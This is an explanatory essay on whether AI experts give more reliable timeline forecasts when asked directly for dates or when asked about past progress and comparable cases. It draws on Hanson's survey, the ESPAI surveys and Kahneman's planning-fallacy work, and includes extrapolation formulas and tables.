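# Direct timeline questions and reference-class questions: which gives more reliable expert forecasts

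## Two ways to ask an expert when something will happen

Forecasts of when a technology will arrive or a project will finish often rest on the judgment of the people who work on it. An interviewer can ask these experts for a date, or can ask how far their field has moved in twenty years or how long similar projects took, and estimate a date from the answers. For artificial intelligence (AI), the two methods have produced dates more than a century apart.

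In January 2015, Katja Grace, who leads the research project AI Impacts, wrote in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?* that AI experts asked to name a date put human-level AI thirty or forty years away (Grace, 2015). But when the economist Robin Hanson asked experts about past progress, most thought their own subfield had covered only 5 to 10 percent of the distance to human ability in twenty years, and few saw progress speeding up. Grace listed nine possible explanations for the discrepancy, including over-optimism, a small and unrepresentative sample, and the possibility that one set of answers was meaningless. She called for experiments that would try both kinds of question on predictions that can be checked sooner.

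Her figure for the direct answers matches the polls of the time. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) sent a questionnaire to four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. Of 549 people, 170 replied, and their median date for an even chance of "high-level machine intelligence" was 2040. The medians for the individual groups were between 2040 and 2050.

### The questions themselves

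A direct question asks the expert for the date of an event, or for its probability by some date. One version in the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), reproduced in AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout*, is "How many years until you expect: a 50% probability of HLMI existing?" HLMI is high-level machine intelligence, with a stricter definition than Müller and Bostrom's. The respondent answers with a number of years, which is the forecast.

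A reference-class question asks the expert what has happened so far, and someone else computes the forecast from the answer. Hanson (2012) asked a past-progress version in *AI Progress Estimate*: "So how far have we come in last twenty years ..." AI Impacts later made the question more precise for its survey, without mentioning any dates. Respondents pictured where their area stood when they entered it, where it stands now, and where it would have to be for software to have roughly human-level abilities at the area's tasks. They then gave the fraction of the whole distance that the area had covered so far.

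Another form of reference-class question asks how long similar projects took other people. The standard example is a story the psychologist Daniel Kahneman told about himself. In the 1970s he led a team writing a textbook on judgment and decision making for Israeli high schools. After about a year he had everyone write down privately how long the draft would take, and the guesses ran from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curriculum development, how long other teams had needed from a comparable stage. Fox said that about 40 percent had never finished, and he could think of none that had finished in less than seven years or taken more than ten. Kahneman's team took eight more years to finish the book.

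Fox's own guess, minutes earlier, had been as optimistic as everyone else's. He already knew the history of the other teams but, as Kahneman wrote in *Beware the 'inside view'*, had not connected it with his forecast until someone asked. Kahneman also warned that the accuracy of Fox's second answer was "surely a fluke" and proves nothing about the method.

### From a fraction to a date

Fox's answer was already in years. A past-progress answer needs one more step. Suppose a field covered a fraction f of the distance in t years. Its average speed was f/t per year, the distance left is 1 − f, and if the average speed holds, the time left is

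t(1 − f)/f.

Simple extrapolation from 10 percent progress in 20 years gives 20 × 0.9/0.1, or 180 years to go, and 5 percent gives 20 × 0.95/0.05, or 380 years. Hanson concluded more loosely from the same numbers that there is at least a century to go at current rates, and maybe a great many centuries. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014) also gives a loose estimate of "over a century".

The formula is very sensitive to small changes in f when f is small, and most of Hanson's respondents gave small values. Answering 6 percent instead of 5 changes the forecast from 380 years to about 313, and it is hard to believe that anyone can tell 5 percent of the way to human-level robotics from 6 percent. When f is around 50 percent, a change of one point shifts the forecast by less than a year.

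It also depends heavily on the assumption of a constant pace. The last column below shows the result for the same expert answer if the pace instead doubles in each new twenty-year period.

| Distance covered in 20 years | Years left at the same pace | Years left if the pace doubles every 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,980 | 112 |
| 5% | 380 | 66 |
| 10% | 180 | 48 |
| 20% | 80 | 30 |
| 50% | 20 | 10 |

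With doubling, the answers that Grace found very hard to reconcile with "thirty or forty years" become 48 to 66 years, which removes most of the conflict. Doubling is only an illustration, and Hanson's respondents mostly denied seeing any acceleration. But one of Grace's nine explanations was that experts may take steady exponential growth for granted and not think of it as acceleration. If so, the people computing the dates added an assumption that the respondents never made.

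A researcher can judge progress in their own subfield, such as machine translation, but turning many such judgments into a date for human-level AI also requires deciding how many subfields must reach human level first. AI Impacts used the median subfield in one calculation. It noted that a few fast subfields might be enough for people to call the result general AI, or that some of the subfields that matter may not exist yet.

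### Three things that go by the name "outside view"

Kahneman and his colleague Amos Tversky named the two approaches in the textbook story. A forecaster who takes the inside view reasons from the particulars of the case. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) blamed overly optimistic forecasts on this habit, which "anchors predictions on plans and scenarios". A forecaster who takes the outside view looks at how similar cases, or earlier stretches of the same case, turned out. The set of similar cases is the reference class. The EA Forum's encyclopedia-style entry *Inside vs. outside view* treats "outside view" as a synonym for reference-class forecasting, which places a new case in the distribution of outcomes of its reference class. According to the entry, people also use the two terms for several other contrasts, and some would rather drop them.

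In arguments over AI dates the term covers at least three procedures, and they need quite different evidence.

Fox looked at comparable cases that had already ended. About 40 percent had failed, and the rest had taken seven to ten years. A range of durations and a failure rate together are close to a probability distribution. Kahneman calls this a baseline prediction, the forecast one would make knowing only the case's category, and he recommends then adjusting it for what is special about the case. The method assumes that the category was chosen sensibly.

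Hanson extrapolated from a field's own past rate of progress and called this "an outside view calculation". It relies on one unfinished case and produces a single number with no spread and no allowance for failure. Kahneman counted a very similar projection as part of the inside view that misled his team. They had projected from the time their first two chapters took, but those chapters were easier than the rest, and nobody had allowed for divorces, illnesses and trouble with the ministry. Hanson's twenty years are a much longer record than two chapters, and a whole field averages over many people's personal setbacks. Still, studies in which forecasts based on finished cases beat those based on plans are weak support for extrapolating from an unfinished case.

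Forecasters can also extrapolate from a measured series. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 synthesis of forecasting methods, distinguishes expert surveys from "compute-centric" models, which project from trends in processing power, hardware investment and the computation used to train AI systems. These data are measured, so nobody has to estimate by feel what 5 percent of the way means. But someone must still judge how much computation, or what test score, amounts to the event, and that judgment can bring all the uncertainty back.

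### The question, the reasoning and the person

Grace suggested, as one possible explanation of the gap, that direct questions produce inside-view reasoning and reference-class questions produce the outside view. This may well be right on average, but it need not hold for any given answer. An expert asked for a date may first think of how badly earlier predictions in the field went, and push the date back. An expert asked for a fraction may already have a date in mind and choose a fraction to fit it. Researchers mostly have to guess how a respondent arrived at an answer.

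Who answers can matter as much as how the question is worded. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute put the same direct question to three groups: when will an AI model succeed 80 percent of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more? The median year by which respondents thought the chance would reach one half was 2028 for superforecasters (people with top records of accuracy in forecasting tournaments), 2030 for AI experts, and 2037 for the public.

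The two surveys whose results puzzled Grace differed in their questions, their format and their respondents. Hanson asked about past progress, in conversation, mostly with people he met at conferences and private events who had about twenty years in a technical specialty. Müller and Bostrom asked about the future, online, and their largest group of respondents came from conferences on artificial general intelligence. They described these participants as committed to the view that the field should return to that goal. The two groups might have given different answers even to the same question. Arguments about which method to trust also confuse the effect of the question with the effect of who answers it. A good tournament record by superforecasters is evidence about a kind of person, and perhaps about the habits of reasoning such people share, but not yet evidence that an ordinary AI researcher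 will answer the past-progress question well.

### What "reliable" can mean

Grace wanted to know which kind of answer is more reliable. The most obvious meaning of "reliable" is that the forecast date is close to the actual one, but this could apply to each expert's forecast or to the group's. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025) on its survey method, Grace concedes that researchers' predictions differ so widely that individual researchers must be fairly inaccurate on average, but adds that this leaves open whether the group's combined judgment is good. Errors in opposite directions can cancel when forecasts are combined.

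Errors do not cancel out if all the forecasters err in the same direction. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against eighteen months of AI progress and found that superforecasters, the public and AI experts had all expected too little, though the experts were less far off. Heads of AI companies expected slightly too much. Readers can correct for a consistent error if they know about it, which they can't do with scattered errors. Todd remarks that a reader who had taken the company heads' "six months" to mean six to eighteen months would have done pretty well.

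A forecaster is well calibrated if about one in ten of the events to which they give a 10 percent chance happens, and likewise for other percentages. Müller and Bostrom asked for the years by which the probability would reach 10, 50 and 90 percent, so one could check calibration with enough such answers about enough different events. A past-progress answer, such as "10 percent in twenty years", contains no probability. Extrapolating it to "180 years left" gives a date, but the probability must still come from somewhere else before calibration can be assessed. Fox's answer did include probabilities, which is an advantage of asking about finished cases.

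The remaining criterion is stability under rewording, which means that two phrasings of the same question should get the same answer. If the answers differ, at least one is wrong, and researchers can discover this on the day of the survey without waiting decades for the event. But stable answers can still be wrong. Müller and Bostrom mention that predictions about AI tend to cluster around "in 25 years or so" no matter when one asks. An expert who always said "25 years" would give the same answer under every rewording but would be wrong in nearly every year of asking.

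### The Expert Survey on Progress in AI

Much of the evidence on AI comes from one series of surveys, the ESPAI, in which AI Impacts has put both kinds of question to the same pool of people since 2016. The respondents are researchers who have recently published at leading AI venues. They numbered 352 in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. For the 2023 round, the organizers widened the pool from two conferences to five conferences and a journal and wrote to about 20,000 researchers, of whom some 15 percent took part. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports a further round, held in 2024. Each respondent answers a randomly assigned part of the questionnaire, and is also randomly assigned to give either probabilities for fixed years or years for fixed probabilities. This avoids much of the problem with the 2015 comparison, since the people answering one version should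 resemble the people answering another. However, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the paper on the 2022 and 2023 rounds, that the respondents are experts in AI research and not in AI forecasting.

The survey has two direct questions about late milestones in AI progress. One is about HLMI, which exists once "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". (Müller and Bostrom used the same abbreviation but required only most human professions, at the level of a typical human, so their dates and the ESPAI's are for different events.) The other is about full automation of labor, or FAOL, the point at which every occupation is fully automatable, meaning that unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents given the FAOL question begin by estimating dates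 for four jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and for a job they expect to be among the last automated.

For both events, respondents were told to ignore work where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". FAOL therefore doesn't require economic deployment on top of capability, although *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes it that way. Such a requirement would be a natural reason for FAOL to come later than HLMI. Without it, machines that can do every task should be able to do every job, or nearly all of them, because every occupation consists of tasks. Yet in all three rounds from 2016 to 2023, respondents dated FAOL more than sixty years after HLMI.

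## The case for asking about past progress

Hanson sees an inconsistency like that sixty-year gap as a reason to distrust the dates. In September 2019, in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he granted that AI researchers who name a date usually say forty or fifty years. He argued that one should test whether to believe them by asking similar questions in different ways and seeing whether the answers agree. He cited the questions about jobs as a case where they do not. The question he prefers goes back to a conference he attended seven years earlier.

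### Hanson's informal survey

Hanson did AI research at Lockheed and NASA from 1985 to 1993. In 2012 he presented a paper at Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI), a conference that probability specialists had founded, and compared the field with what he remembered from 21 years before. The demonstration that impressed him most was a program that described simple videos in sentences. Human judges rated 26.7 percent of its sentences true and found that 7.9 percent described something important in the video. Hanson thought this was good work on a very hard problem. He guessed that the probability-related areas he knew best had come 5 to 10 percent of the way to human-level abilities in twenty years, without noticeable acceleration. A few colleagues at the conference with twenty years in the field roughly agreed.

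Over the next five years he put the question to other researchers he met, and added their answers to his post. These are most of them, as Hanson and AI Impacts list them:

| Added | Person | Subfield | Distance covered in 20 years | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Melanie Mitchell | Analogical reasoning | 5% | Steady |
| 2012 | Murray Shanahan | Knowledge representation | 10% | Steady |
| 2013 | Wendy Hall | Computer-assisted training | Under 1% | Not given |
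| 2013 | Claire Cardie | Natural language processing | 20% | Not given |
| 2013 | Boi Faltings | Constraint satisfaction | Past human level 20 years ago | Not given |
| 2014 | Aaron Dollar | Robotic grasping | Under 1% | Speeding up |
| 2015 | Francesca Rossi | Constraint reasoning | 10% | Slowing down |
| 2015 | David Kelley | Big data analysis | 5% | Speeding up in the last 2–3 years |
| 2016 | Henry Kautz | Language | 10% | Speeding up in the last 5 years |
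| 2016 | Jeff Legault | Robotics | 5% | Speeding up in the last 5 years |
| 2017 | Thore Husfeldt | Human-understandable explanation | Under 0.5% | Not given |

The full list has fifteen usable answers, if the UAI colleagues count as one. The median is 5 percent, which implies nearly four centuries by simple extrapolation. Two of the answers barely fit the question. Timothy Meese, who said 5 percent, studies early visual processing in humans, and Margaret Boden, who also said 5 percent, was not answering for a particular subfield.

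An obvious objection is that Robin Hanson asked only a few people, whom he chose himself, and their answers matched his own estimate. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organization, used "people Robin Hanson happened to ask about AI progress" as an example of a sample without objective selection. The blogger Scott Alexander objected that Hanson had passed over Müller and Bostrom's survey, which used validated techniques, for an informal one that suited his views. The blog post *AGI Timelines* (2016) weighs two ways of avoiding bias: careful sampling, which is a basic requirement of science, and taking the outside view, because ignoring it causes large, well-documented errors. The post concludes that the advice of the forecasting experts Philip Tetlock and Nate Silver favors neither side. Tetlock recommends balancing the inside and outside views.

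In Hanson's defense, he published the answers as they came in, including some that don't support his view, such as Cardie's and Faltings's. But he had published his own estimate before he asked anyone outside UAI. Peter Norvig answered after coming to one of Hanson's talks, and others answered at small closed meetings. Some respondents may well have known which number he expected.

A larger sample would help with that, but not with the disagreements between people who know the same subject. Faltings and Kautz both said that computers had reached human level in constraint satisfaction (finding values that meet a set of conditions, as in timetabling) twenty years earlier. Rossi, an expert in the closely related field of constraint reasoning, put progress at 10 percent and said it was slowing down. On language, Cardie's estimate of 20 percent implies 80 more years at the same pace, and Kautz's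 10 percent implies 180. These experts had watched much the same history, so they probably differed over what would count as human level, which the question doesn't define.

Hanson tried to remove one kind of bias by asking about each field as people had conceived of it twenty years earlier, because anyone looking back can pick out areas that happened to do well. But this method misses progress in areas nobody had thought of in 1992. *AGI Timelines* makes the similar point that some changes in how researchers see AI are fads, but others reflect a better understanding of the problem.

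### Why a record might be better than a date

Hanson starts from what experts have seen. Someone who has worked on hard problems for twenty years knows which ones are still unsolved and which methods failed on them. Hanson's example in 2019 was AlphaGo, a program that had beaten champions at the board game Go. A veteran can list the simplifying assumptions that made Go easier than most tasks, while an outsider sees the program and thinks that human-level AI must be close. Hanson had made the same mistake in 1983, when as a graduate student he read about impressive AI demonstrations, concluded that the machines were getting close, and left for Silicon Valley.

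People who stay in one subfield for twenty years are a selected group, because researchers who have solved their problems or lost faith in their methods tend to move on. Those who remain know the obstacles to their own approach very well, but may be slow to notice that someone else has found a way around them. It is hard to avoid asking veterans, since nobody else can compare 1992 with 2012 from memory, but relying on them probably affects the answers. In the 2016 ESPAI, people with at least twenty years in their subfield reported slower progress than respondents in general, which could be because they know more or because of who stays.

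Hanson uses construal-level theory, a psychological account of how people think about near and distant things, to explain how a direct question affects the person answering it. When people think about something distant and abstract, they trust simple theories too much and neglect messy details. When they think about something close at hand, they see all the difficulties. For example, people are sure that they will have a happy marriage but much less sure that their current relationship will work next week, although a happy marriage consists of such weeks. "When will there be human-level AI?" prompts the distant kind of thinking, while "How far have you got on your own problems in twenty years?" prompts the near kind. Hanson told AI Impacts that the second question seemed to him "a more reliable basis for projection".

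However, experts have watched only the distance already covered. The distance still to go is as remote and abstract as any date, and the fraction completed depends on both. In *When will computers be smarter than humans*, Hanson later wrote that "we are quite bad at judging distances in this terrain", because our minds feel simple to us while most of their complexity is hidden. He meant this as a warning to people who think AI is close, but it applies equally to a researcher deciding whether a field is 5 percent or 15 percent of the way there.

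### Where the obstacles go missing

The idea that stories about the future leave out obstacles long predates the argument over AI. In *Intuitive Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1977) distinguished singular information, about the case at hand, from distributional information, about how similar cases turned out. Forecasters rely on singular information even when it is scanty and unreliable. Kahneman and Tversky blamed this habit for what they called the planning fallacy, the tendency of scientists and writers, among others, to underestimate how long a project will take despite having missed past schedules. The error often occurred even when people were penalized for underestimating, so wishful thinking did not fully explain it.

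Their explanation is partly arithmetic. A builder finishes on time only if there are no late deliveries, no strikes, no unusual weather, and so on. Each of these is unlikely, so the builder's plan includes none of them. But if there are ten independent hazards, each with a 10 percent chance of occurring, the chance that at least one occurs is 65 percent. People who know this and add a safety margin usually add too little, because they start from the original estimate and don't adjust it enough.

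Kahneman and Tversky also thought that the form of the question could help. People asked what a new product will cost to develop tend to add up the costs of its components. They are more likely to remember how other projects overran if they are asked the equivalent question of by what percentage the cost will exceed the budget. Kahneman and Tversky therefore recommended asking "how long do such projects usually last?" as well as asking about the difficulties of the current project. Hanson's question is likewise meant to change what experts think about by changing what they report.

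The last step in the argument is to have someone other than the expert work out the forecast, and Kahneman's textbook team illustrates why. Its members had professional expertise in the logic of forecasting. In the 1993 account by Kahneman and Lovallo, from which *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote* reprints a long extract, Kahneman heard Fox's figures for the other teams and then asked whether their own team had any advantage over them. Fox could think of none, and rated the team slightly below average in resources and potential. Nobody disputed that the figures were relevant, but the team stopped discussing them and carried on. By the time the book was finished, the ministry had lost its enthusiasm, and Kahneman reports that nobody ever used it. If people can accept a record and still not forecast from it, there is a good case for asking the expert only for the record and working out the forecast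 separately.

### From one project to a whole field

Hanson appeals to the curriculum case in the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Robin Hanson on Predicting the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. But Kahneman's team was forecasting its own work, while a researcher who predicts when human-level AI will arrive is mostly forecasting other people's. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* objects that the planning fallacy only justifies correcting for a known bias, not extrapolating trends in general. In a comparison from *The Outside View isn't magic*, someone with records of many finished projects can measure how optimistic people are by checking first estimates against actual durations. No human-level AI has been finished, so we can't measure the optimism in forecasts of when one will be.

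Kahneman and Tversky saw this difficulty in 1977. One of their examples of an essentially unique forecasting problem was the date by which researchers would find an effective cure for leukemia. They wrote that an expert with little or no distributional information must rely on the particulars of the case. Human-level AI looks much more like a cure for leukemia than like a school textbook. Kahneman and Tversky did suggest a way around the problem for some long-term forecasts. For example, one could predict England's share of the world market in a future transport system by starting from its present shares in other technologies and adjusting for the trend. Hanson's method makes a similar substitution, but it replaces the missing distribution with the history of a single case.

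A building project also differs from a research field because its plan needs every step to work, so almost anything unforeseen causes delay. A research field can reach its goal by any of several routes, and some surprises can be shortcuts. A researcher who tells a simple story about the future of AI leaves out the other routes and the shortcuts. This weakens the argument that forecast dates must be too early, though it doesn't show that they are too late.

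Hanson answers that large shortcuts are rare. He told AI Impacts that in every academic field, the most cited papers receive a relatively small share of all citations. From about 1800 on, the biggest improvements in locomotives likewise made up a small fraction of the total gain. He accepted that AlphaGo was a jump, but thought it was no bigger than others in seventy years of computing. Citations are a rough measure of progress because they reflect attention rather than how much better anything works. Hanson also allowed that fields might differ "in some more fundamental sense".

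The size of the jumps also determines how uncertain an extrapolated date should be. Suppose the average expectation is two centuries. Hanson reasoned that if human-level AI depends on a single discovery that could come at any time, the chance is about 1 in 200 every year, including next year. If it takes thousands of small improvements, the wait will be perhaps 10 percent longer or shorter than two centuries, and next year is almost ruled out. So his confidence that human-level AI is not close depends on his view of innovation as well as the survey.

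The choice of subfields also matters. *AGI Timelines* points out that "subfield" can mean a task, such as vision, or an approach to building intelligence. If AI needs all the tasks, the median subfield is a sensible guide, and the slow ones may matter more. If the subfields are competing approaches, one success can make the rest obsolete, as neural networks had largely done to genetic algorithms by 2016. Hanson's list includes both tasks, such as language and grasping, and knowledge representation, which is closer to an approach.

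Hanson's claim was in any case one of degree: he believes the answers about past progress "somewhat more" than the dates. Kahneman and Tversky didn't want to discard the direct answer either. They proposed a formula for combining it with the record:

corrected estimate = class average + r × (direct estimate − class average),

where r is the correlation between such direct estimates and what actually happens. In their example, a publisher expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, and books of its kind sell 4,000 on average. The publisher can pick the better seller from a pair of manuscripts 80 percent of the time, which gives a rough r of 2 × 0.8 − 1, or 0.6. The corrected estimate is 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000 = 8,800. They cautioned that nobody had yet evaluated the procedure systematically. For human-level AI, moreover, both the class average and r are unknown.

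### How steady the pace has to be

Hanson says the past is a guide only while the field stays in a similar regime, meaning similar problems, tools, people and incentives. His survey contains a hint that the regime was changing. Of the nine answers that mention pace, four report acceleration, three a steady pace and two a slowdown. The three most recent of the nine, from July 2015 to July 2016, all report acceleration within the previous two to five years.

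A twenty-year average hides a change like that. Suppose a field has covered 5 percent of the distance in twenty years, but 3 of those 5 points came in the last five years. At the twenty-year average rate, the rest would take 380 years. At the rate of the last five years, it would take about 158, so the forecast depends on the window chosen. In 2012 Hanson described the opposite change in his own area, where he said progress had arguably slowed over thirty years because Judea Pearl's 1988 book had been such a big advance.

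Even expecting progress to continue at the same pace is a strong assumption. In the podcast, Hanson said that hardware improves at a fairly steady rate, doubling roughly every two years, and that this is a cause of better software. If so, the experts' 5 percent came while computers became about a thousand times more powerful. Another 380 years at that rate would take 190 more doublings, a factor of about 10<sup>57</sup>, which is beyond physical limits. Hardware growth may stop and slow progress with it, but evolution produced human intelligence with far less computation than this. The fraction seems more likely to climb much faster than a straight line as computers approach the power the task requires.

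### What Hanson has forecast since

Hanson has also reasoned from past AI booms. He told the Future of Life Institute that they have come about every thirty years, and that people in each one expected a dramatic change soon. If such forecasts have failed five times, he suggested, the chance that the current one is right may be no more than one in five. That is much higher than a smooth extrapolation over several centuries would give. The estimate also depends on whether the latest boom belongs with the earlier ones, the kind of dispute that *The Outside View isn’t magic* calls "reference class tennis".

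In the same interview he repeated the twenty-year calculation and said that his past attempts had given several centuries, but he now applied it to a different event, when computers and software would earn as much as human workers. He stressed that the estimate assumed nothing else intervened. A collapse of civilization could stop progress, and an unusually large innovation or brain emulations (computer copies of individual human brains) could speed it up. He thought emulations might make the economy double every month.

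Hanson was willing to bet on the economic version. According to *AI Boom Bet Offers*, spending on computer and electronics hardware fell from 2.3 percent of the US economy in 1997 to 1.56 percent in 2012. He offered odds of 20 to 1 that this share would not rise above 5 percent by 2025, and reported that no one had yet taken the bet.

Later, after text and image generators such as GPT-3 and DALL-E had made the news, an editor asked Hanson directly by what year there would be an even chance of artificial general intelligence. He answered roughly 2150, with wide uncertainty, and was "pretty sure" that it would not come within thirty years. This fits his original conclusion of at least a century, but it is about 240 years earlier than the date obtained by simple extrapolation from the median answer in his own survey. As evidence, he cited AI's share of what the world economy pays for work, which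 he described as very low and rising very slowly.

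## The case for asking for the date directly

A direct question lets experts use information that a question about past progress leaves out. Hanson, for example, based his answer of 2150 on the share of the world's pay that goes to AI, which he did not ask about in his own survey. Researchers also know whether their field's budgets are growing, how many people it is hiring, how much computing power is on order, and which methods have recently started to work. One of the nine explanations that Grace listed in 2015 was that researchers have "further information not captured in the past progress and acceleration estimates", and in particular reasons to expect acceleration.

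Some of this information is about the future. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a panel's predictions of the total capacity of the world's data centers of 100 megawatts or more in 2026, 2027 and 2030. The International Energy Agency put it at 36 gigawatts in 2024, and the experts expected major increases. In a pilot study with the same institute, METR (2025), which evaluates AI models, asked 8 experts in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters how likely it is that, if AI matches top human researchers on various AI research tasks by 2027, AI progress will then become more than three times as fast. Experts can't settle that question from twenty years of experience in a subfield, because no AI did such work in those years.

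More information would never make an ideal forecaster's prediction worse, but it did for Kahneman's textbook team, which had more to go on than Fox's figures for other teams. The case for the direct question therefore depends on whether the information the past-progress question leaves out would improve forecasts more than the biases it avoids would harm them. Most arguments for the direct question are criticisms of the past-progress question.

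### When the pace is growing

Suppose an expert reports a fraction f of the distance covered in twenty years, and the pace doubles every d years and was already doing so during those twenty. Adding up the progress year by year gives the cumulative progress after t years, counted from the start of the twenty:

P(t) = f × (2<sup>t/d</sup> − 1) / (2<sup>20/d</sup> − 1).

This equals f at t = 20, as it should. The field reaches its goal when P(t) = 1, so the time left is

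d × log<sub>2</sub>(1 + (2<sup>20/d</sup> − 1)/f) − 20.

If an expert answers that the field made 10 percent of the progress in twenty years, and the pace doubles every ten, the bracket is 1 + 3/0.1, or 31. Its base-2 logarithm is about 4.95, so the total time is about 49.5 years, of which about 30 are left. If the pace doubles every five years, about 16 are left. At a constant pace, the same answer gave 180 years left.

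| Distance covered in 20 years | Years left at a constant pace | Pace doubles every 10 years | Pace doubles every 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,980 | 62 | 33 |
| 5% | 380 | 39 | 21 |
| 10% | 180 | 30 | 16 |
| 20% | 80 | 20 | 11 |

Halving an expert's answer for the fraction roughly doubles the forecast wait if the pace of progress is constant, but adds only about one doubling time if the pace is growing. In the second case, the growth rate, which the past-progress question leaves out, matters much more than the fraction.

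By the same formula, an estimate of "10 percent in twenty years" is consistent with a date forty years off if the pace of progress doubles about every 15 years. For "5 percent", the pace must double about every 10. Neither rate is unreasonably fast for a field whose computers, by Hanson's account, double in power every two years. With doubling every 15 years, about 4 of the 10 percentage points would come from the first decade and 6 from the second, and few people could notice that difference from memory. So the dates other experts gave could still be right, even though Hanson's respondents said they saw no acceleration.

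Also asking whether progress is accelerating doesn't provide enough information to correct the past-progress answer. The 2016 ESPAI asked whether progress had been faster in the first or the second half of the respondent's time in the field, and most chose the second. That gives the direction of the change, but the formula also requires how much more progress came in the second half. For someone with twenty years in the field, twice as much means that the pace doubles every ten years, and four times as much means that it doubles every five.

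A more awkward problem is that people may use different scales for the two questions, as Grace suggested. Consider savings that start at $1,000 and double every ten years, with a goal of $1 million. They reach $100,000 after about 66 years and $1 million after about 100, so the first tenth of the goal takes two-thirds of the time. Growth has not accelerated in the ordinary sense, since the interest rate never changed. If AI researchers think of growth this way, they would report "10 percent, and steady" for a field that had already gone through two-thirds of the time it needed.

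But the owner could also measure progress in doublings, and say after 66 years that the savings are two-thirds of the way there. Simple extrapolation from that answer gives the right date. If Hanson's respondents were counting something like doublings, their "5 percent" does mean centuries. The analyst can't tell from the answer which scale the expert used.

This is a serious objection to simple extrapolation, but it doesn't show that experts who name dates have judged the acceleration well. An answer of "forty years" could rest on a careful estimate of future investment, or on none at all. Knowing about inputs can also lead an expert to name a later date. In *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander lists a worldwide shortage of computing power around 2028 among the things that might slow AI more than he expects. The shortage would matter more if better algorithms turn out to have depended on more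 computing.

Whether hardware progress drives software progress is disputed. Hanson has argued that software improved about as fast as hardware costs fell, which suggests that the hardware made the software gains possible. *AGI Timelines* replies that a common cause could have driven both, and gives Hanson less than a 50 percent chance of being right. It also doubts his prediction that AI progress will slow relative to economic growth, even if he is right that hardware progress is slowing. An expert who names a date has implicitly taken a position on these questions, but the date alone doesn't show what it is.

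### A distance without a unit

Progress toward human-level language or vision has no agreed unit, unlike a locomotive's progress toward 100 miles an hour. For example, 26.7 percent of the sentences from the video program that impressed Hanson in 2012 were true, but only 7.9 percent described something important. If the field had started from nothing twenty years earlier and a person would score 100 percent on both measures, simple extrapolation would put human-level performance 55 years away by the first measure and 233 years away by the second.

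Evolution gives a more extreme example. In a 2008 blog debate about the future of AI with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, Hanson dated animal brains to about 600 million years ago and humans to about 2 million. When evolution was more than 99 percent of the way, in time, from the first brains to human ones, there were still no humans, and the cleverest animal alive could have done almost none of today's jobs.

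A forecaster could extrapolate from a better unit of progress. In *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, a 2025 podcast interview, Erdil and Besiroglu say that extrapolating the share of the economy that AI has automated would give a timeline of centuries. They associate this calculation with Hanson and reject it. They would rather ask how many core abilities AI needs for a very broad economic impact, and how many of these it has gained in the last ten or fifteen years. They also measure past progress in computing power, which they say grew by nine or ten orders of magnitude in ten years of AI progress. On that scale, a decade of tenfold annual growth equals several decades of slower growth, and the forecast depends on how many more factors of ten the world can afford.

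Computing power is at least measurable, but the amount required isn't fixed. Yudkowsky recalled that he used to predict when computers would match the brain's hardware. He stopped after realizing that the hardware needed depends on how clever the programmers are and how closely they copy the brain.

These difficulties are problems with the phrase "fraction of the distance" more than with records in general. Fox, the curriculum expert, reported finished projects in years and had no trouble with units. A direct answer is also in years, which is an advantage because anyone can compare two dates and eventually score them. But an expert who says 2060 must have some idea of how much work is left, and has no better unit for measuring it than Hanson's respondents had.

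The rule for combining subfields into one date can affect the result more than anything else. If one subfield reaching human level were enough, Hanson's list would put human-level AI in the past, since Faltings said that constraint satisfaction had reached that level twenty years earlier. With the median subfield, the list implies 380 years. If every subfield has to reach human level, Husfeldt's answer of under 0.5 percent for human-understandable explanation puts the date around the year 6000.

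The first rule is clearly wrong, because programs that excelled at constraint satisfaction could do little else. The last rule is closest to the literal definition of HLMI, which covers every task, though it looks absurd. The median, which AI Impacts used, is a compromise that fits some looser idea of general ability.

The answers suggest that respondents had no common scale. In AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (2020), answers about machine learning as a whole implied human-level performance 12 years sooner than answers about narrow subfields. If a field can't be finished before its parts, they should have implied a later date, not an earlier one. The set of subfields also depends on whom the organizers invite. The machine learning researchers surveyed in the 2016 ESPAI named 42 subfields, but did not name analogical reasoning or knowledge representation, which are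 both on Hanson's list.

A direct question leaves each respondent to solve the subfield problem privately. A roboticist may assume that nothing counts as human-level AI until robots can use their hands, while a language researcher may think that language is most of what human-level AI requires. Both must also judge subfields in which they have never worked. Their dates will differ, and readers will have no way to tell why. In the past-progress calculation, the rule is at least written down, and a reader who dislikes the median can use another rule.

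### Which cases are similar enough

The hard part of answering a question about comparable cases is choosing the cases. In *Multitudinous outside views* (2020), the superforecaster David Manheim describes trying to predict the price of Tesla's stock, then at $1,800, six months ahead. The stock had traded between $200 and $1,000 for 90 percent of the previous year, but that range didn't help him. Comparing Tesla with other car companies was no better, and the few stocks that had gone up ninefold in a year were all very unlike Tesla.

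A forecaster could use several reference classes to estimate the chance that Kim Jong-un will survive some period. North Korean men have a life expectancy of 68. Kim's brother died at 46, his father at 70 and his grandfather at 82. Dictators seem a more relevant class than men in general, and dictators of small countries more relevant still. But North Korea is the only small nuclear power whose dictator remembers what happened to Qaddafi after he gave up his nuclear program, so that class has one member. Manheim concludes that a forecaster's model of the world determines the class. For example, a demographer will think of lifespans, while a political scientist will think of regimes.

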